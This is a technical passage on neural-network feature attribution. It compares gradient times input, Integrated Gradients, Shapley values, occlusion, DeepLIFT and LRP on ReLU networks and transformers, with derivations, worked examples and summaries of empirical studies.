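The number of corners doubles with each feature. Ancona, Öztireli and Gross (2019), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values Approximation*, needed 262,144 evaluations per input to compute exact Shapley values for a network with 18 features. The box condition is easier to check for units in the first hidden layer. Such a unit's weighted sum is lowest when each feature takes whichever of its two values makes the sum smaller, and highest when each takes the other value. If the lowest and highest sums have the same sign, the unit does not switch anywhere in the box.

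The box condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the proof by Sun and Sundararajan, the gap between IG and baseline Shapley for two features depends only on the mixed derivative inside the box. On a ReLU network this derivative is zero away from the kinks, so any gap comes from kinks inside the box. A kink parallel to an axis, as in $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1)$, can make gradient times input differ from IG, but it does not make IG differ from baseline Shapley. A slanted kink can also leave IG and baseline Shapley equal. For $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1)$ at $(1,1)$ with a zero baseline, the kink extends equally far on both sides of the diagonal, and both methods give $(0.5, 0.5)$, while gradient times input gives $(1,1)$.

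### The functions on which every method agrees

With a zero baseline, no feature changes sign inside the box. The box condition therefore holds at every input if $f$ is affine wherever the features keep their signs, which for two features means on each quadrant. The weights may differ from one quadrant to the next, but continuity limits how. The two quadrants that meet along the positive $x_1$ axis must give the same outputs there, so they must have the same weight for $x_1$. The weight of a feature can therefore depend only on that feature's own sign, and the function has the form

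$$f(x) = f(0) + \sum_i h_i(x_i), \qquad h_i(t) = \begin{cases} p_i\,t & \text{if } t \ge 0,\\ q_i\,t & \text{if } t < 0.\end{cases}$$

A simple nonlinear example is $|x_1| + |x_2|$. At $(2,-3)$ the output is 5, and every method gives $(2,3)$.

This class and the proofs below that no other functions qualify are derived here, not taken from a published source. They assume that $f$ is continuous and has a gradient away from kinks.

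For ReLU networks, the proof compares how gradient times input and baseline Shapley behave at a kink. The 2019 paper by Ancona and colleagues lists continuity as an axiom, meaning that nearly identical inputs should get nearly identical attributions. Baseline Shapley satisfies this on any continuous function because it is a weighted sum of finitely many of the function's outputs. Gradient times input violates it on $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$, where moving the input from $(0.99, 1)$ to $(1.01, 1)$ changes the attributions from $(0,0)$ to $(1.01, -1)$. The same move changes the baseline Shapley attributions only from $(0.495, -0.495)$ to $(0.51, -0.5)$.

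If the slope in $x_i$ changes at a kink, gradient times input jumps by that change times $x_i$, which is zero only where $x_i = 0$. Baseline Shapley is continuous, so if the two methods agree at every input where the gradient exists, the slope in $x_i$ can change only where $x_i = 0$. All kinks then lie on the boundaries between orthants (quadrants when there are two features), so $f$ is affine within each orthant and has the form above. On a ReLU network, if these two methods agree at every such input, IG, occlusion and LRP-0 agree with them too, as does DeepLIFT if the network has no hidden biases.

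For other functions, whether the attributions agree depends on which methods are compared. Take $\sqrt{x_1x_2}$ for positive features. It is homogeneous of degree 1, so gradient times input equals IG, and both methods assign half of the output to each feature. Baseline Shapley also splits the output equally, because the output is zero unless both features are present. But occluding either feature removes the whole output, so occlusion assigns the whole output to each feature.

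| Function and input | Gradient times input and IG | Baseline Shapley | Occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias-free example network at $(2,1)$ | $(8, 1)$ | $(7.5, 1.5)$ | $(7, 1)$ |
| $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ at $(3,1)$ | $(3, -1)$ | $(2.5, -0.5)$ | $(2, -1)$ |
| $\sqrt{x_1x_2}$ at $(4,9)$ | $(3, 3)$ | $(3, 3)$ | $(6, 6)$ |
| $\lvert x_1\rvert + \lvert x_2\rvert$ at $(2,-3)$ | $(2, 3)$ | $(2, 3)$ | $(2, 3)$ |

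Requiring occlusion to agree as well rules out functions like $\sqrt{x_1x_2}$. If occlusion equals a complete method at every input, its attributions must add up to $f(x) - f(0)$. For two features this means

$$\big[f(x_1,x_2) - f(0,x_2)\big] + \big[f(x_1,x_2) - f(x_1,0)\big] = f(x_1,x_2) - f(0,0),$$

which rearranges to $f(x_1,x_2) = f(x_1,0) + f(0,x_2) - f(0,0)$, an additive function. With more features, the same equation gives $f(x)$ in terms of inputs with one more feature set to zero, and repeating the step again leads to an additive function. As shown earlier, gradient times input is correct on an additive function only if each term, measured from its value at zero, is a straight line on either side of zero. This gives the same class as before.

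Inputs on a kink need separate treatment because the gradient does not exist there. *RiskTrace* (2026), a paper on attributing financial risk, replaces it with the gradients of the neighbouring pieces and everything between them. For $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$ at $(1,1)$, this allows any attribution on the line segment from $(0,0)$ to $(1,-1)$. For $|x_1|+|x_2|$ at $(0,2)$, the slope in $x_1$ can be anything from $-1$ to $1$, but multiplying it by $x_1 = 0$ always gives zero, so this function's attributions are unique even on its kinks.

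The nonlinear functions in the class need a kink exactly at the baseline, which rules out networks with smooth activations. If the methods must agree for every baseline, only linear functions plus a constant remain. Moving the baseline leaves the old kink inside some boxes, as in the earlier example of a single ReLU with baseline $-1$.

### Sensitivity-n and Proposition 4

In their earlier paper on gradient-based methods, Ancona and colleagues studied full agreement using a property they call Sensitivity-n. A method satisfies it if, for every set of $n$ features, their attributions add up to the change in output from setting all of them to zero. Sensitivity-1 requires each attribution to equal the feature's occlusion value, and when $n$ is the total number of features, the property is completeness. A method that satisfies Sensitivity-n for every $n$ also equals baseline Shapley, because each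 feature then changes the output by the same amount whichever other features are present.

Their Proposition 4 states that gradient times input, IG, LRP-epsilon, DeepLIFT and occlusion all satisfy Sensitivity-n for every $n$ if and only if the model is linear or "behaves linearly for a selected task", and that the methods are then equivalent.

Their proof, in Appendix A.3, defines a linear model as a sum of terms $a_ix_i + b_i$. They add that if a model has this form only on the inputs of a task, the argument holds for those inputs. For the "only if" half, they assert that every nonlinear model has two features for which removing both changes the output by a different amount than the sum of the changes from removing each alone. One number per feature cannot match both the separate and the joint changes, so Sensitivity-1 or Sensitivity-2 must fail.

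The assertion is false for additive functions. Removing both features from $x_1^2 + x_2$ changes the output by exactly the sum of the two separate changes. The proposition's conclusion still holds for this function, because gradient times input assigns $2x_1^2$ to the first feature. But the conclusion is false for $|x_1|+|x_2|$ if the inputs can be positive or negative. This function is not linear, but all five methods agree on its natural bias-free network and satisfy Sensitivity-n for every $n$.

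Whether "behaves linearly" covers this case depends on the inputs. If both features are always positive, as raw pixel brightness is, $|x_1|+|x_2|$ equals $x_1+x_2$ for every input in the task, and the proposition covers it. If the features take both signs, no single choice of $a_i$ and $b_i$ fits, so the function is an exception. Such inputs are common. For example, the images of digits and objects in Ancona and colleagues' experiments have pixel values from $-1$ to 1. The "only if" half would hold for ReLU networks if "behaves linearly" meant affine on the box of each separate input, but the appendix requires one formula for all the task's inputs.

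Ancona and colleagues also describe a sentiment classifier's near-linear behaviour as each word contributing independently of its context. Such independence makes a function additive, but not necessarily linear.

The "if" half has a gap too, and it concerns DeepLIFT. The proof replaces every nonlinearity with the identity, but a ReLU network can compute a linear function while its units still switch. The following example, also derived here, combines the two equivalent networks that Sundararajan and colleagues used against DeepLIFT:

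$$x_1 + \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big) - \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big).$$

The last two terms always cancel, so the network computes $x_1$. At $(3,1)$ with a zero baseline, DeepLIFT gives the two cancelling terms $(1.5,-0.5)$ and $(2,-1)$, so its total attribution is

$$(3 + 1.5 - 2,\ \ {-0.5} + 1) = (2.5,\ 0.5).$$

Removing $x_2$ does not change the output, so DeepLIFT violates Sensitivity-1 on a model whose output is exactly linear. Gradient times input, LRP-0, IG, occlusion and baseline Shapley all give $(3,0)$.

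Ancona and colleagues (2019) write that occlusion, gradient times input, IG and DeepLIFT produce different attributions on nonlinear models. This fairly describes most ReLU networks, but not every nonlinear model, since the four methods agree on $|x_1|+|x_2|$. A first-layer unit that combines two features has a slanted kink, and unless other units cancel that kink exactly, gradient times input and baseline Shapley differ at some inputs.

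## How far trained ReLU networks depart from the conditions

Most ReLU networks have biases, so the proof that gradient times input equals IG from a zero baseline does not apply to them. On image classifiers the two methods differ greatly, although they could give similar results in a network whose biases had little effect. They often agree better on small text and tabular models, but most of those comparisons use correlations, which ignore some of the differences.

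### Image classifiers with and without biases

Hesse and colleagues trained three image classifiers on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories, and then trained each one again without biases. On the validation images, they compared gradient times input with IG from zero, which they approximated with 128 gradient evaluations. They measured the disagreement by averaging

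$$\frac{|\mathrm{IG}_i - a_i|}{|\mathrm{IG}_i|}$$

over all input values and all images, where $a_i$ is gradient times input. Top-5 accuracy in the table is the share of images whose correct category is among the network's five highest scores.

| Network | Difference from IG, with biases | Difference from IG, without biases | Top-5 accuracy, with biases | Top-5 accuracy, without biases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
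| AlexNet | 79.0% | 1.2% | 79.21% | 78.54% |
| VGG16 | 97.8% | 0.4% | 90.44% | 90.25% |
| ResNet-50 | 93.8% | 0.0% | 92.56% | 91.12% |

An attribution of zero for every pixel would score 100%, so by this measure gradient times input on the ordinary VGG16 was about as far from IG as a blank map. But the measure exaggerates differences at pixels where IG is close to zero. Suppose IG gives two pixels 1 and 0.01, and gradient times input gives them 1.1 and 0.03. The relative differences are 10% and 200%, which average 105%, although the absolute differences add up to only 12% of the total attribution. The measure also doesn't account for rankings, so an attribution of twice IG would score 100% even though its heatmap would look the same after rescaling.

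Hesse and colleagues say the small differences in the bias-free networks come from approximating the IG integral numerically. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the gradient of such a network is constant along the path, so the number of steps should not matter. Rounding errors, magnified when divided by tiny IG values, seem a more likely cause.

Removing the biases lowered accuracy by 0.19 to 1.44 percentage points. Hesse and colleagues had expected a larger drop, and suggest that the networks learn some kind of averaging that compensates for the missing biases. Their ResNet-50 has no batch normalisation, so the table does not cover the standard version, whose normalisation layers also act as biases.

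Hesse and colleagues tested whether the attributions identify important pixels by blurring each image's pixels in order from the least to the most positive attribution and recording how high the correct category's logit stayed. On the bias-free AlexNet, gradient times input and IG both scored 7.38, compared with 3.81 for a random order. On the ordinary AlexNet, IG scored 7.57, but they did not report a score for gradient times input, so we cannot tell from their results how much the 79% difference matters for finding important pixels.

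### How many linear regions the path crosses

Gradient times (input minus baseline) equals IG if the path between baseline and input stays in one linear region. In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) showed how to find every region the path crosses. They first cut the path wherever the weighted sum of a first-layer unit passes through zero, which leaves segments on which the first layer is affine. The first layer maps each segment to another straight segment, so they can repeat the procedure layer by layer. The gradient is constant on each final segment, so multiplying it by the change in each feature along that segment, then summing over segments, gives IG exactly.

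One of their examples is a small loan model that contains the unit $\mathrm{ReLU}(-1.7\,x_1 + x_2 + 3)$, where $x_1$ is age and $x_2$ is income in thousands of dollars. An applicant moves from age 20 and an income of \$30,000 to age 30 and \$50,000. The weighted sum rises from $-1$ to 2, so the unit switches on a third of the way along. The gradient is $(0, 0)$ before that point and $(-1.7, 1)$ after it, which makes IG

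$$\tfrac23\,(-1.7 \cdot 10,\ 1 \cdot 20) \approx (-11.3,\ 13.3).$$

These attributions sum to 2, the unit's change in output. Gradient times (input minus baseline) gives $(-17, 20)$, which sums to 3.

Sotoudeh and Thakur applied the method to three convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, with a black image as the baseline. They also tested the usual approximation of IG, which averages gradients at evenly spaced points. They used enough points for the attributions to add up to approximately the right total, as Sundararajan and colleagues recommend.

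| Network | Linear pieces per path | Error of sampled IG | Samples for 5% error, left sum | Samples for 5% error, trapezoidal rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2,583 | 24.95% | 137 | 92 |
| Medium | 3,579 | 24.05% | 150 | 92 |
| Big | 14,065 | 45.34% | 269 | 223 |

The path crosses thousands of linear regions, so these networks are very far from meeting the condition. Many neighbouring regions must have similar gradients, though, because one or two hundred samples usually give a good approximation. The average sample counts exclude images that needed more than 1,000 samples. The trapezoidal rule, which averages the gradients at the two ends of each step, needed fewer samples than the left sum, which uses only the gradient at the start.

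The errors of 25% to 45% also show that completeness is a poor test of whether IG has converged. Errors at different pixels can cancel in the sum, so the total can look right long before the individual attributions are accurate. Hesse and colleagues instead chose 128 steps by checking how much the attributions still differed from those with 300 steps. Their IG values for the ordinary networks may still be off by several percent, which is small compared with differences of 79% to 98%.

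A baseline close to the input does not necessarily solve the problem. Sotoudeh and Thakur also followed the path from an image to an adversarial copy, which is an image altered very slightly so that the network misclassifies it. Even this short path crossed many linear regions, and the gradient at the original image differed from the gradients along the path by more than 250% on average. Adversarial paths are unusual in that they crossed more regions than random paths of the same length. Networks given adversarial training, which makes them more robust to such changes, had as few as one-fifth as many regions along the paths.

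### Predicting what happens when features are removed

Ancona and colleagues measured how close each method comes to Sensitivity-n, the property that the attributions of any $n$ features add up to the effect of setting them to zero. For each input and each $n$, they drew 100 random sets of $n$ features and computed the correlation between the summed attributions and the changes in output when those features were set to zero. They averaged the correlations over about 1,000 inputs, with $n$ ranging from 1 to about 80% of the features.

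They tested networks of very different sizes. For handwritten digits, they trained a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 512 units and a small convolutional network, each in four versions with different activation functions. They also used a convolutional network for CIFAR-10, which was 80.5% accurate, and Inception V3, a much larger ImageNet classifier. For text, they trained an LSTM and a network with a single hidden layer of 250 ReLUs to classify IMDB film reviews, and both were 87.3% accurate.

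On the IMDB network with one hidden layer, all the methods had nearly perfect correlations for almost every $n$. Ancona and colleagues conclude that this network is close to linear. DeepLIFT and IG were guaranteed to agree, because they are equal on any network with one hidden layer and a linear output. The evidence for near-linearity is that gradient times input and occlusion did equally well, and that the summed attributions predicted the effect of removing many words at once.

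Near-perfect correlations do not prove that the attributions are equal, especially in this test, which compared attributions for whole words. The network represents each word by 32 numbers, and Ancona and colleagues summed the attributions of these numbers before comparing methods, so disagreements within a word could cancel.

On the image classifiers, occlusion was necessarily best for single features, because it measures exactly the effect of removing one feature. Its correlation fell steadily as $n$ grew, and IG and DeepLIFT were better at predicting the effect of removing many pixels together. On Inception V3, all the gradient-based methods often got the sign of the effect wrong.

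DeepLIFT diverged from IG on the LSTM, which multiplies activations together. Ancona and colleagues did not give DeepLIFT a special rule for products, so their version uses the ordinary gradient there. They illustrate the problem with

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1)\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2).$$

At $(3, 2)$ with a zero baseline, both factors are 2 and the output is 4. This version of DeepLIFT gives $(4, 4)$, which sums to 8, twice the output, while IG gives about $(2.67, 1.33)$. The LSTM result therefore comes more from a missing rule for products than from a general weakness of DeepLIFT on deep networks.

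### Simulated data with known effects

In *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, Koenen and Wright (2024) checked attributions against simulated data, where the true effect of each feature is known. Each outcome was the sum of the effects of 12 independent features plus noise, and the effects were linear, piecewise linear or discontinuous. They trained ReLU networks with three hidden layers on 4,000 examples and repeated each setting 200 times. For each feature, they then computed the correlation between its true effects and its attributions across 1,000 test examples.

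IG and DeepLIFT with a mean baseline hardly differed from methods that average over many baselines to approximate Shapley values. All correlated strongly with the true effects. Gradient times input did nearly as well on linear effects but clearly worse on nonlinear ones. It also did worse when the features were not centred on zero, because zero was then an unusual value. Koenen and Wright conclude that reported disagreements between methods are mainly due to different baselines.

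This is what the theory predicts for additive functions, where a different baseline shifts all of a feature's IG or Shapley attributions by the same constant. The shift doesn't affect that feature's correlation, but it can change which feature ranks first for a given prediction. Koenen and Wright saw this pattern on COMPAS, a dataset about criminal reoffending, where several methods correlated highly feature by feature but ranked the features of individual people differently. Their simulations had no interactions, so the results cannot show how often IG and Shapley values disagree when features interact.

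Correlation also hides errors of scale. One of their introductory examples includes the term $x_3^2$. They write that gradient times input gives the expected distribution of effects, but for this term it gives $x_3 \cdot 2x_3$, which is twice the true effect and would still correlate perfectly with it.

A more recent simulation does include interactions. In *AGOP-IxG*, Katakam (2026) trained ReLU networks with four hidden layers to sort examples with 20 features into three classes. Only the first five or six features affected the correct class. In the linear task, the correct class was the one with the highest weighted sum of features plus some noise. The other two tasks used squares, products and trigonometric functions. The features had mean zero, so gradient times input and IG had the same baseline. The Shapley values came from DeepExplainer, which approximates them by averaging DeepLIFT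 attributions over many baselines. The table shows the average rank correlation between the sizes of the attributions and the sizes of the true effects.

| Task | Gradient times input | Integrated Gradients | DeepExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.521 | 0.559 | 0.642 |
| Sparse nonlinear | 0.400 | 0.403 | 0.511 |
| Interactions | 0.431 | 0.432 | 0.466 |

The methods gave different results even on the linear task. The equivalence for linear models requires the network itself to be linear, and a ReLU network trained on data from a linear rule usually isn't. On that task, gradient times input assigned 30% of its total attribution to the 15 irrelevant features, IG 25% and DeepExplainer 16%. The gap between gradient times input and IG in the first row of the table is weak evidence that one is better, because it is smaller than the variation between the four runs.

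On the other two tasks, gradient times input and IG have nearly identical scores, but their attributions may still differ, because two methods can be equally far from the true effects in different directions. For these tasks, Katakam defined the true effects as gradient times input on the function that generated the data, which may favour gradient times input.

A low score can also result from the network rather than the attribution method. The network may use irrelevant features because it has learned noise in the training data. Even a perfect classifier may not compute the scores that Katakam used to define the ground truth, because adding the same function to every logit leaves the predictions unchanged. These simulations therefore measure the network's errors together with the method's.

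### Relevance propagation on the Lorenz-63 system

In an August 2026 study of a chaotic convection model, Higgs and colleagues compared all the main methods on one ReLU network. The network had hidden layers of 128, 64 and 64 units and predicted the convection model's three variables a short time ahead, explaining 99.99% of their variance. Because it had only three inputs, they could compute Shapley values exactly. They computed attributions for every input-output pair at 500 points, which gave 4,500 numbers per method, and correlated these between methods.

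Gradient times input had a correlation of 0.95 with LRP-epsilon. With LRP-0 and the bias in the denominator, the correlation would have been exactly 1, by the identity for ReLU networks. The shortfall probably comes from the stabiliser, since the fairly large $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 shrinks the contributions of weakly active units. LRP-gamma also had a correlation of 0.95 with gradient times input, but it used the gamma rule in only one layer and the epsilon rule in the others. Switching that one layer alone to the alpha-beta rule with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, which discards negative contributions, lowered the correlation to 0.68, or 0.50 if one ignores signs.

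IG and exact Shapley values formed a separate group, with similar but not identical attributions. Higgs and colleagues attribute the gap between the groups to how the methods work, but the baseline may explain part of it. IG and Shapley used the system's mean state as the baseline. Gradient times input uses zero, which in the system's original coordinates is a state it never visits after settling down. If Higgs and colleagues multiplied the gradient by the original values, as their description of the maps suggests, the two groups differed in baseline as well as formula.

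The study also found that a network can predict well in a simulation even if its gradients don't match those of the true function. Attributions were closest to those derived from the system's equations where the system is unstable and the network's forecasts are worse. In stable regions, small errors do not grow, so a network can forecast accurately even if its sensitivity to each input is wrong.

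### Recent comparisons on real data

Some recent studies report close agreement, especially after averaging over many predictions. Katakam ranked the features of two financial datasets by their average attribution, replaced the top-ranked ones with their means and retrained the network. On the income dataset, the area under the accuracy curve was 0.3942 for gradient times input, 0.3940 for IG and 0.3974 for DeepExplainer. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) compared DeepLIFT with GradientSHAP, which averages gradients between the input and many baselines, on a network that detects brief awakenings in sleep recordings. The two methods' overall rankings of the recording channels were very strongly correlated. But for individual recordings, they agreed less well on some channels, including the pulse, which both ranked as important overall.

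Xie and Al-Moubayed, like Katakam, used DeepExplainer on their small ReLU network for film reviews. Both studies therefore compare IG with an average of DeepLIFT attributions, and that average can differ from the Shapley value when features interact. As Sarpong and Commey argue, one should trace a disagreement to the value function, the path or the axioms behind each method before concluding that one method is more sophisticated than another.

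The numbers for large image classifiers are now mostly of historical interest. Hesse and colleagues published theirs in 2021, for architectures introduced between 2012 and 2015, and the exact IG calculations on CIFAR-10 date from 2019. No one seems to have published a repeat of either measurement on a current image model. The 2026 studies that include a Shapley method used networks with 3 to 116 inputs, and only the study with 3 inputs computed exact Shapley values. No one has yet measured how far gradient times input, IG and exact baseline Shapley differ on a large modern ReLU network when all three share one baseline.

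## Transformers: which conditions fail and what freezing restores

The ReLU networks in the earlier sections only add, scale and clip their activations. Transformers also divide activations by their own size and multiply them by one another, which breaks homogeneity, additivity and the identity between LRP-0 and gradient times input. The usual remedy is to freeze some of the input-dependent factors, treating them as constants during the backward pass. Freezing enough of them makes the network linear apart from its biases, and all the methods agree on this frozen network. But it is a different function from the original, and the two are sure to match only at the input being explained.

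A transformer represents each token (a word or part of a word) by a vector of numbers. Each layer contains an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP block, which processes each token separately. A skip connection adds each block's output to the token's vector, and the running total is called the residual stream.

### Normalisation has degree zero

Layer normalisation (LayerNorm) keeps the vectors at a similar size. It subtracts the mean of a token's vector from each entry, divides by the standard deviation of the entries, multiplies by learned weights and adds a learned shift. Many newer models use RMSNorm, which divides by the root mean square instead and omits the mean subtraction and usually the shift. Unlike batch normalisation, LayerNorm still computes its divisor from each input after training, so it remains nonlinear.

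Ignore the shift for now, along with the small stabiliser that prevents division by zero. If we double the vector, its standard deviation doubles too, and the result does not change. Normalisation is therefore positively homogeneous of degree zero, and Euler's identity with $k = 0$ gives

$$\sum_i x_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x) = 0.$$

So gradient times input through a normalisation layer sums to zero, whatever the output is. For example, $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1/\sqrt{x_1^2 + x_2^2}$ at $(3,4)$ has output 0.6, since the vector has length 5. The partial derivatives are $x_2^2/5^3 = 0.128$ and $-x_1x_2/5^3 = -0.096$, so gradient times input is $(0.384, -0.384)$. If we treat the length as the constant 5, the function becomes $x_1/5$ and the attribution is $(0.6, 0)$, which sums to the output.

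Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, work out the case with a stabiliser $\varepsilon$. The relevance below the layer is then the relevance above it times

$$1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}[x]}{\varepsilon + \mathrm{Var}[x]} = \frac{\varepsilon}{\varepsilon + \mathrm{Var}[x]}.$$

With a variance of 1 and $\varepsilon = 10^{-5}$, about 0.001% of the relevance passes through a normalisation layer. Skip connections carry relevance around most of these layers, so the attribution to the input tokens does not vanish completely. However, models such as GPT-2 and Llama also normalise the residual stream just before computing the logits, and no skip connection bypasses that step. Gradient times input on the final residual stream therefore sums to almost zero even when the logit is large.

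### Attention and gates count contributions twice

In attention, each token sends out a query, which the model compares with a key from every token it can attend to. The comparison gives scores $q_i$, and softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The output is the weighted average of the tokens' value vectors $v_i$:

$$y = \sum_i p_i v_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{e^{q_i}}{\sum_k e^{q_k}}.$$

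A token can affect $y$ through its value and through the weights. Gradient times input gives full credit for the value and adds credit for the weights, so the total is usually wrong. Ali and colleagues prove that the error is twice the covariance between scores and values under the weights $p_i$, multiplied by the gradient at the output. They assume that scores and values have mean zero, which their derivation does not need, but it does need scores without biases. Scores and values come from the same tokens, so the covariance is rarely zero.

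For a small example, let each token be a single number. Two tokens have the values $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = -1$, a third token supplies the query $x' = 1$, and the scores are $q_i = x'x_i$. The weights are 0.881 and 0.119, so the output is 0.762. The table gives the output's attributions, all computed with a baseline of zero.

| Method | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Query $x'$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 1.091 | 0.091 | 0.420 | 1.602 |
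| Weights frozen | 0.881 | −0.119 | 0 | 0.762 |
| AttnLRP | 0.493 | −0.007 | 0.105 | 0.591 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.764 | −0.236 | 0.233 | 0.762 |
| Baseline Shapley | 0.715 | −0.285 | 0.331 | 0.762 |

No two rows agree, even for a single attention head with three numbers as input. The gradient-times-input attributions sum to more than twice the correct total, and the one for $x_2$ has the opposite sign from the other methods. Freezing the attention weights restores the correct total but assigns zero to the query, even though the output would be zero without the query because the two tokens would cancel. AttnLRP is a variant of relevance propagation, explained below.

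The MLP blocks of many current models contain a gated activation such as SwiGLU. SwiGLU computes two weighted sums of the same input, applies $\mathrm{Swish}(t) = t \cdot \mathrm{sigmoid}(t)$ to one and multiplies the results. If the gate were a ReLU without a bias, doubling the input would quadruple the output, so the function would have degree 2 and gradient times input would sum to twice the output. With Swish, the function has no fixed degree. If the gate had no nonlinearity, the product would be quadratic, and by Sun and Sundararajan's theorem, IG and baseline Shapley would agree on it for every baseline.

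Older models such as GPT-2 have no gate and use GELU, which multiplies $t$ by $\Phi(t)$, the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below $t$. GELU is slightly negative for negative inputs. At $t = -1$ its value is $-0.159$ and its slope is $-0.083$, so gradient times input gives $+0.083$, which is wrong in both sign and size.

### How freezing turns LRP into gradient times input

Each of these operations multiplies something linear in the input by a factor that also depends on the input. The factor is one over the standard deviation in LayerNorm, the weights $p_i$ in attention, and $\Phi(t)$ in GELU. Ali and colleagues freeze the first two with PyTorch's `detach` function, which stops the gradient at those factors but leaves the forward pass unchanged. The frozen layers are then linear, and on linear layers LRP-0 equals gradient times input, so running ordinary gradient times input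 on the modified network gives the LRP attributions without any special backward code. In their tests, this took 0.012 seconds per example, compared with 0.017 for the unmodified version, because backpropagation covers fewer paths.

Freezing $\Phi(t)$ in GELU also gives the LRP-0 rule, because GELU's LRP-0 factor $\sigma(t)/t$ is exactly $\Phi(t)$. This factor always lies between 0 and 1, so GELU avoids the instability that sigmoid and softplus cause. The same applies to Swish, whose factor is the sigmoid. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) reports that early implementations, including that of Ali and colleagues, left out this step in the MLP blocks.

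We can freeze a product of two input-dependent quantities in more than one way. In the earlier example, the product $x_1x_2$ equals 6 at $(2,3)$.

| Rule for the product | Factor of 2 | Factor of 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient times input | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Freeze the first factor | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Freeze the second factor | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Half each | 3 | 3 | 6 |

The last three rules all conserve relevance, so conservation alone is not enough to choose between them. On this product, the half rule matches IG and baseline Shapley with a zero baseline. One can implement it by replacing $ab$ with $\tfrac12 ab$ plus a frozen copy of $\tfrac12 ab$, which keeps the output unchanged and halves the gradient.

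Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, object that freezing the attention weights avoids the nonlinearity without explaining it. AttnLRP sends half of the relevance to the values and half to the weights, and then passes the weights' half back through the softmax to the queries and keys. If $R_i$ is the relevance of weight $p_i$, the corresponding score receives

$$q_i\Big(R_i - p_i\sum_j R_j\Big).$$

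This is gradient times input applied to the softmax alone, and it does not conserve relevance. In the attention example, the softmax receives 0.381 from the weights and passes on only 0.210. Achtibat and colleagues justify the loss by noting that softmax returns $1/N$ for each of $N$ inputs even when all are zero, so it behaves as if it had a hidden bias that absorbs the missing relevance. They also report that rules that force conservation at the softmax can become numerically unstable.

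Arras and colleagues show that one can implement AttnLRP, too, as gradient times input on a modified network. The earlier software replaced the backward function of every layer, which was slower and harder to maintain. They also point out that the relevances add up exactly to the logit only if all biases in the model are zero, as one would expect with the bias in the denominator, and suggest setting the biases to zero as a test of an implementation. (For AttnLRP the softmax loss would remain, so the test is exact only for the version with frozen weights.)

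*Revisiting LRP* identifies a separate conservation problem, which is that LRP methods for transformers have ignored positional encoding. If a model adds a position vector to each token's embedding, some relevance belongs to the position vectors, so the relevance assigned to the token embeddings alone does not sum to the model's output.

### Does conservation make attributions more faithful?

Ali and colleagues first tested conservation by plotting the sum of the attributions against the output score for a sentiment classifier and a handwritten-digit classifier. When they froze the attention weights and normalisation, the points lay close to the diagonal, with small deviations that probably come from biases. With gradient times input, the points lay far from the diagonal, and on the digits the sums were almost anticorrelated with the scores.

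Next they tested whether the attributions identify the tokens that matter. They replaced every token in a text with a placeholder, then restored the real tokens from most to least relevant and recorded the probability of the correct class. A larger area under the resulting probability curve means the method ranked the useful tokens higher. For molecules, they added atoms to an empty graph in the same way.

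| Method | Film reviews (SST-2) | Film reviews (IMDB) | Emotions in tweets | Molecules (BACE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.664 | 0.673 | 0.516 | 0.624 |
| Gradient times input | 0.847 | 0.920 | 0.652 | 0.646 |
| Attention weights frozen | 0.855 | 0.911 | 0.675 | 0.645 |
| Normalisation frozen | 0.907 | 0.935 | 0.735 | 0.702 |
| Both frozen | 0.908 | 0.939 | 0.750 | 0.707 |

Most of the gain comes from freezing the normalisation. Freezing the attention weights alone helped on two of these datasets and slightly hurt on the other two. This fits the algebra, since normalisation cancels nearly all the relevance that passes through it, while the error in attention depends on a covariance that may be small.

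Later studies apply the same idea to components inside a language model. In activation patching, a researcher runs the model on one prompt, replaces one component's activation with its value from a second prompt, and measures the change in output. This is occlusion with the second prompt as the baseline, and it needs a separate run for each component. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once by multiplying the change in each activation by the gradient. This is gradient times (input minus baseline), up to a sign that depends on the direction of the patch.

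In *RelP*, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) replace the gradient in attribution patching with the LRP coefficient. Their method, relevance patching, freezes the normalisation, the attention weights and the nonlinear factor in GELU or Swish, and uses the half rule for gates. They tested it on 100 pairs of prompts in which the model must identify who receives an object, as in "Then, Anna and Ben went to the shop. Ben gave a book to", where the answer is Anna. The second prompt in each pair swaps the two people's roles. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with the true patching effects was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for relevance patching. Relevance patching did better across the eight models they tested, from 70 million to 7 billion parameters, with the largest gains on MLP outputs and the residual stream.

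They also used relevance patching to find the internal features that Pythia-70M, a small language model, uses to match verbs to their subjects. The sets of features it found were about as faithful as those from IG, and it needed only one backward pass. As in the earlier tests, similar scores do not show that the attributions are equal.

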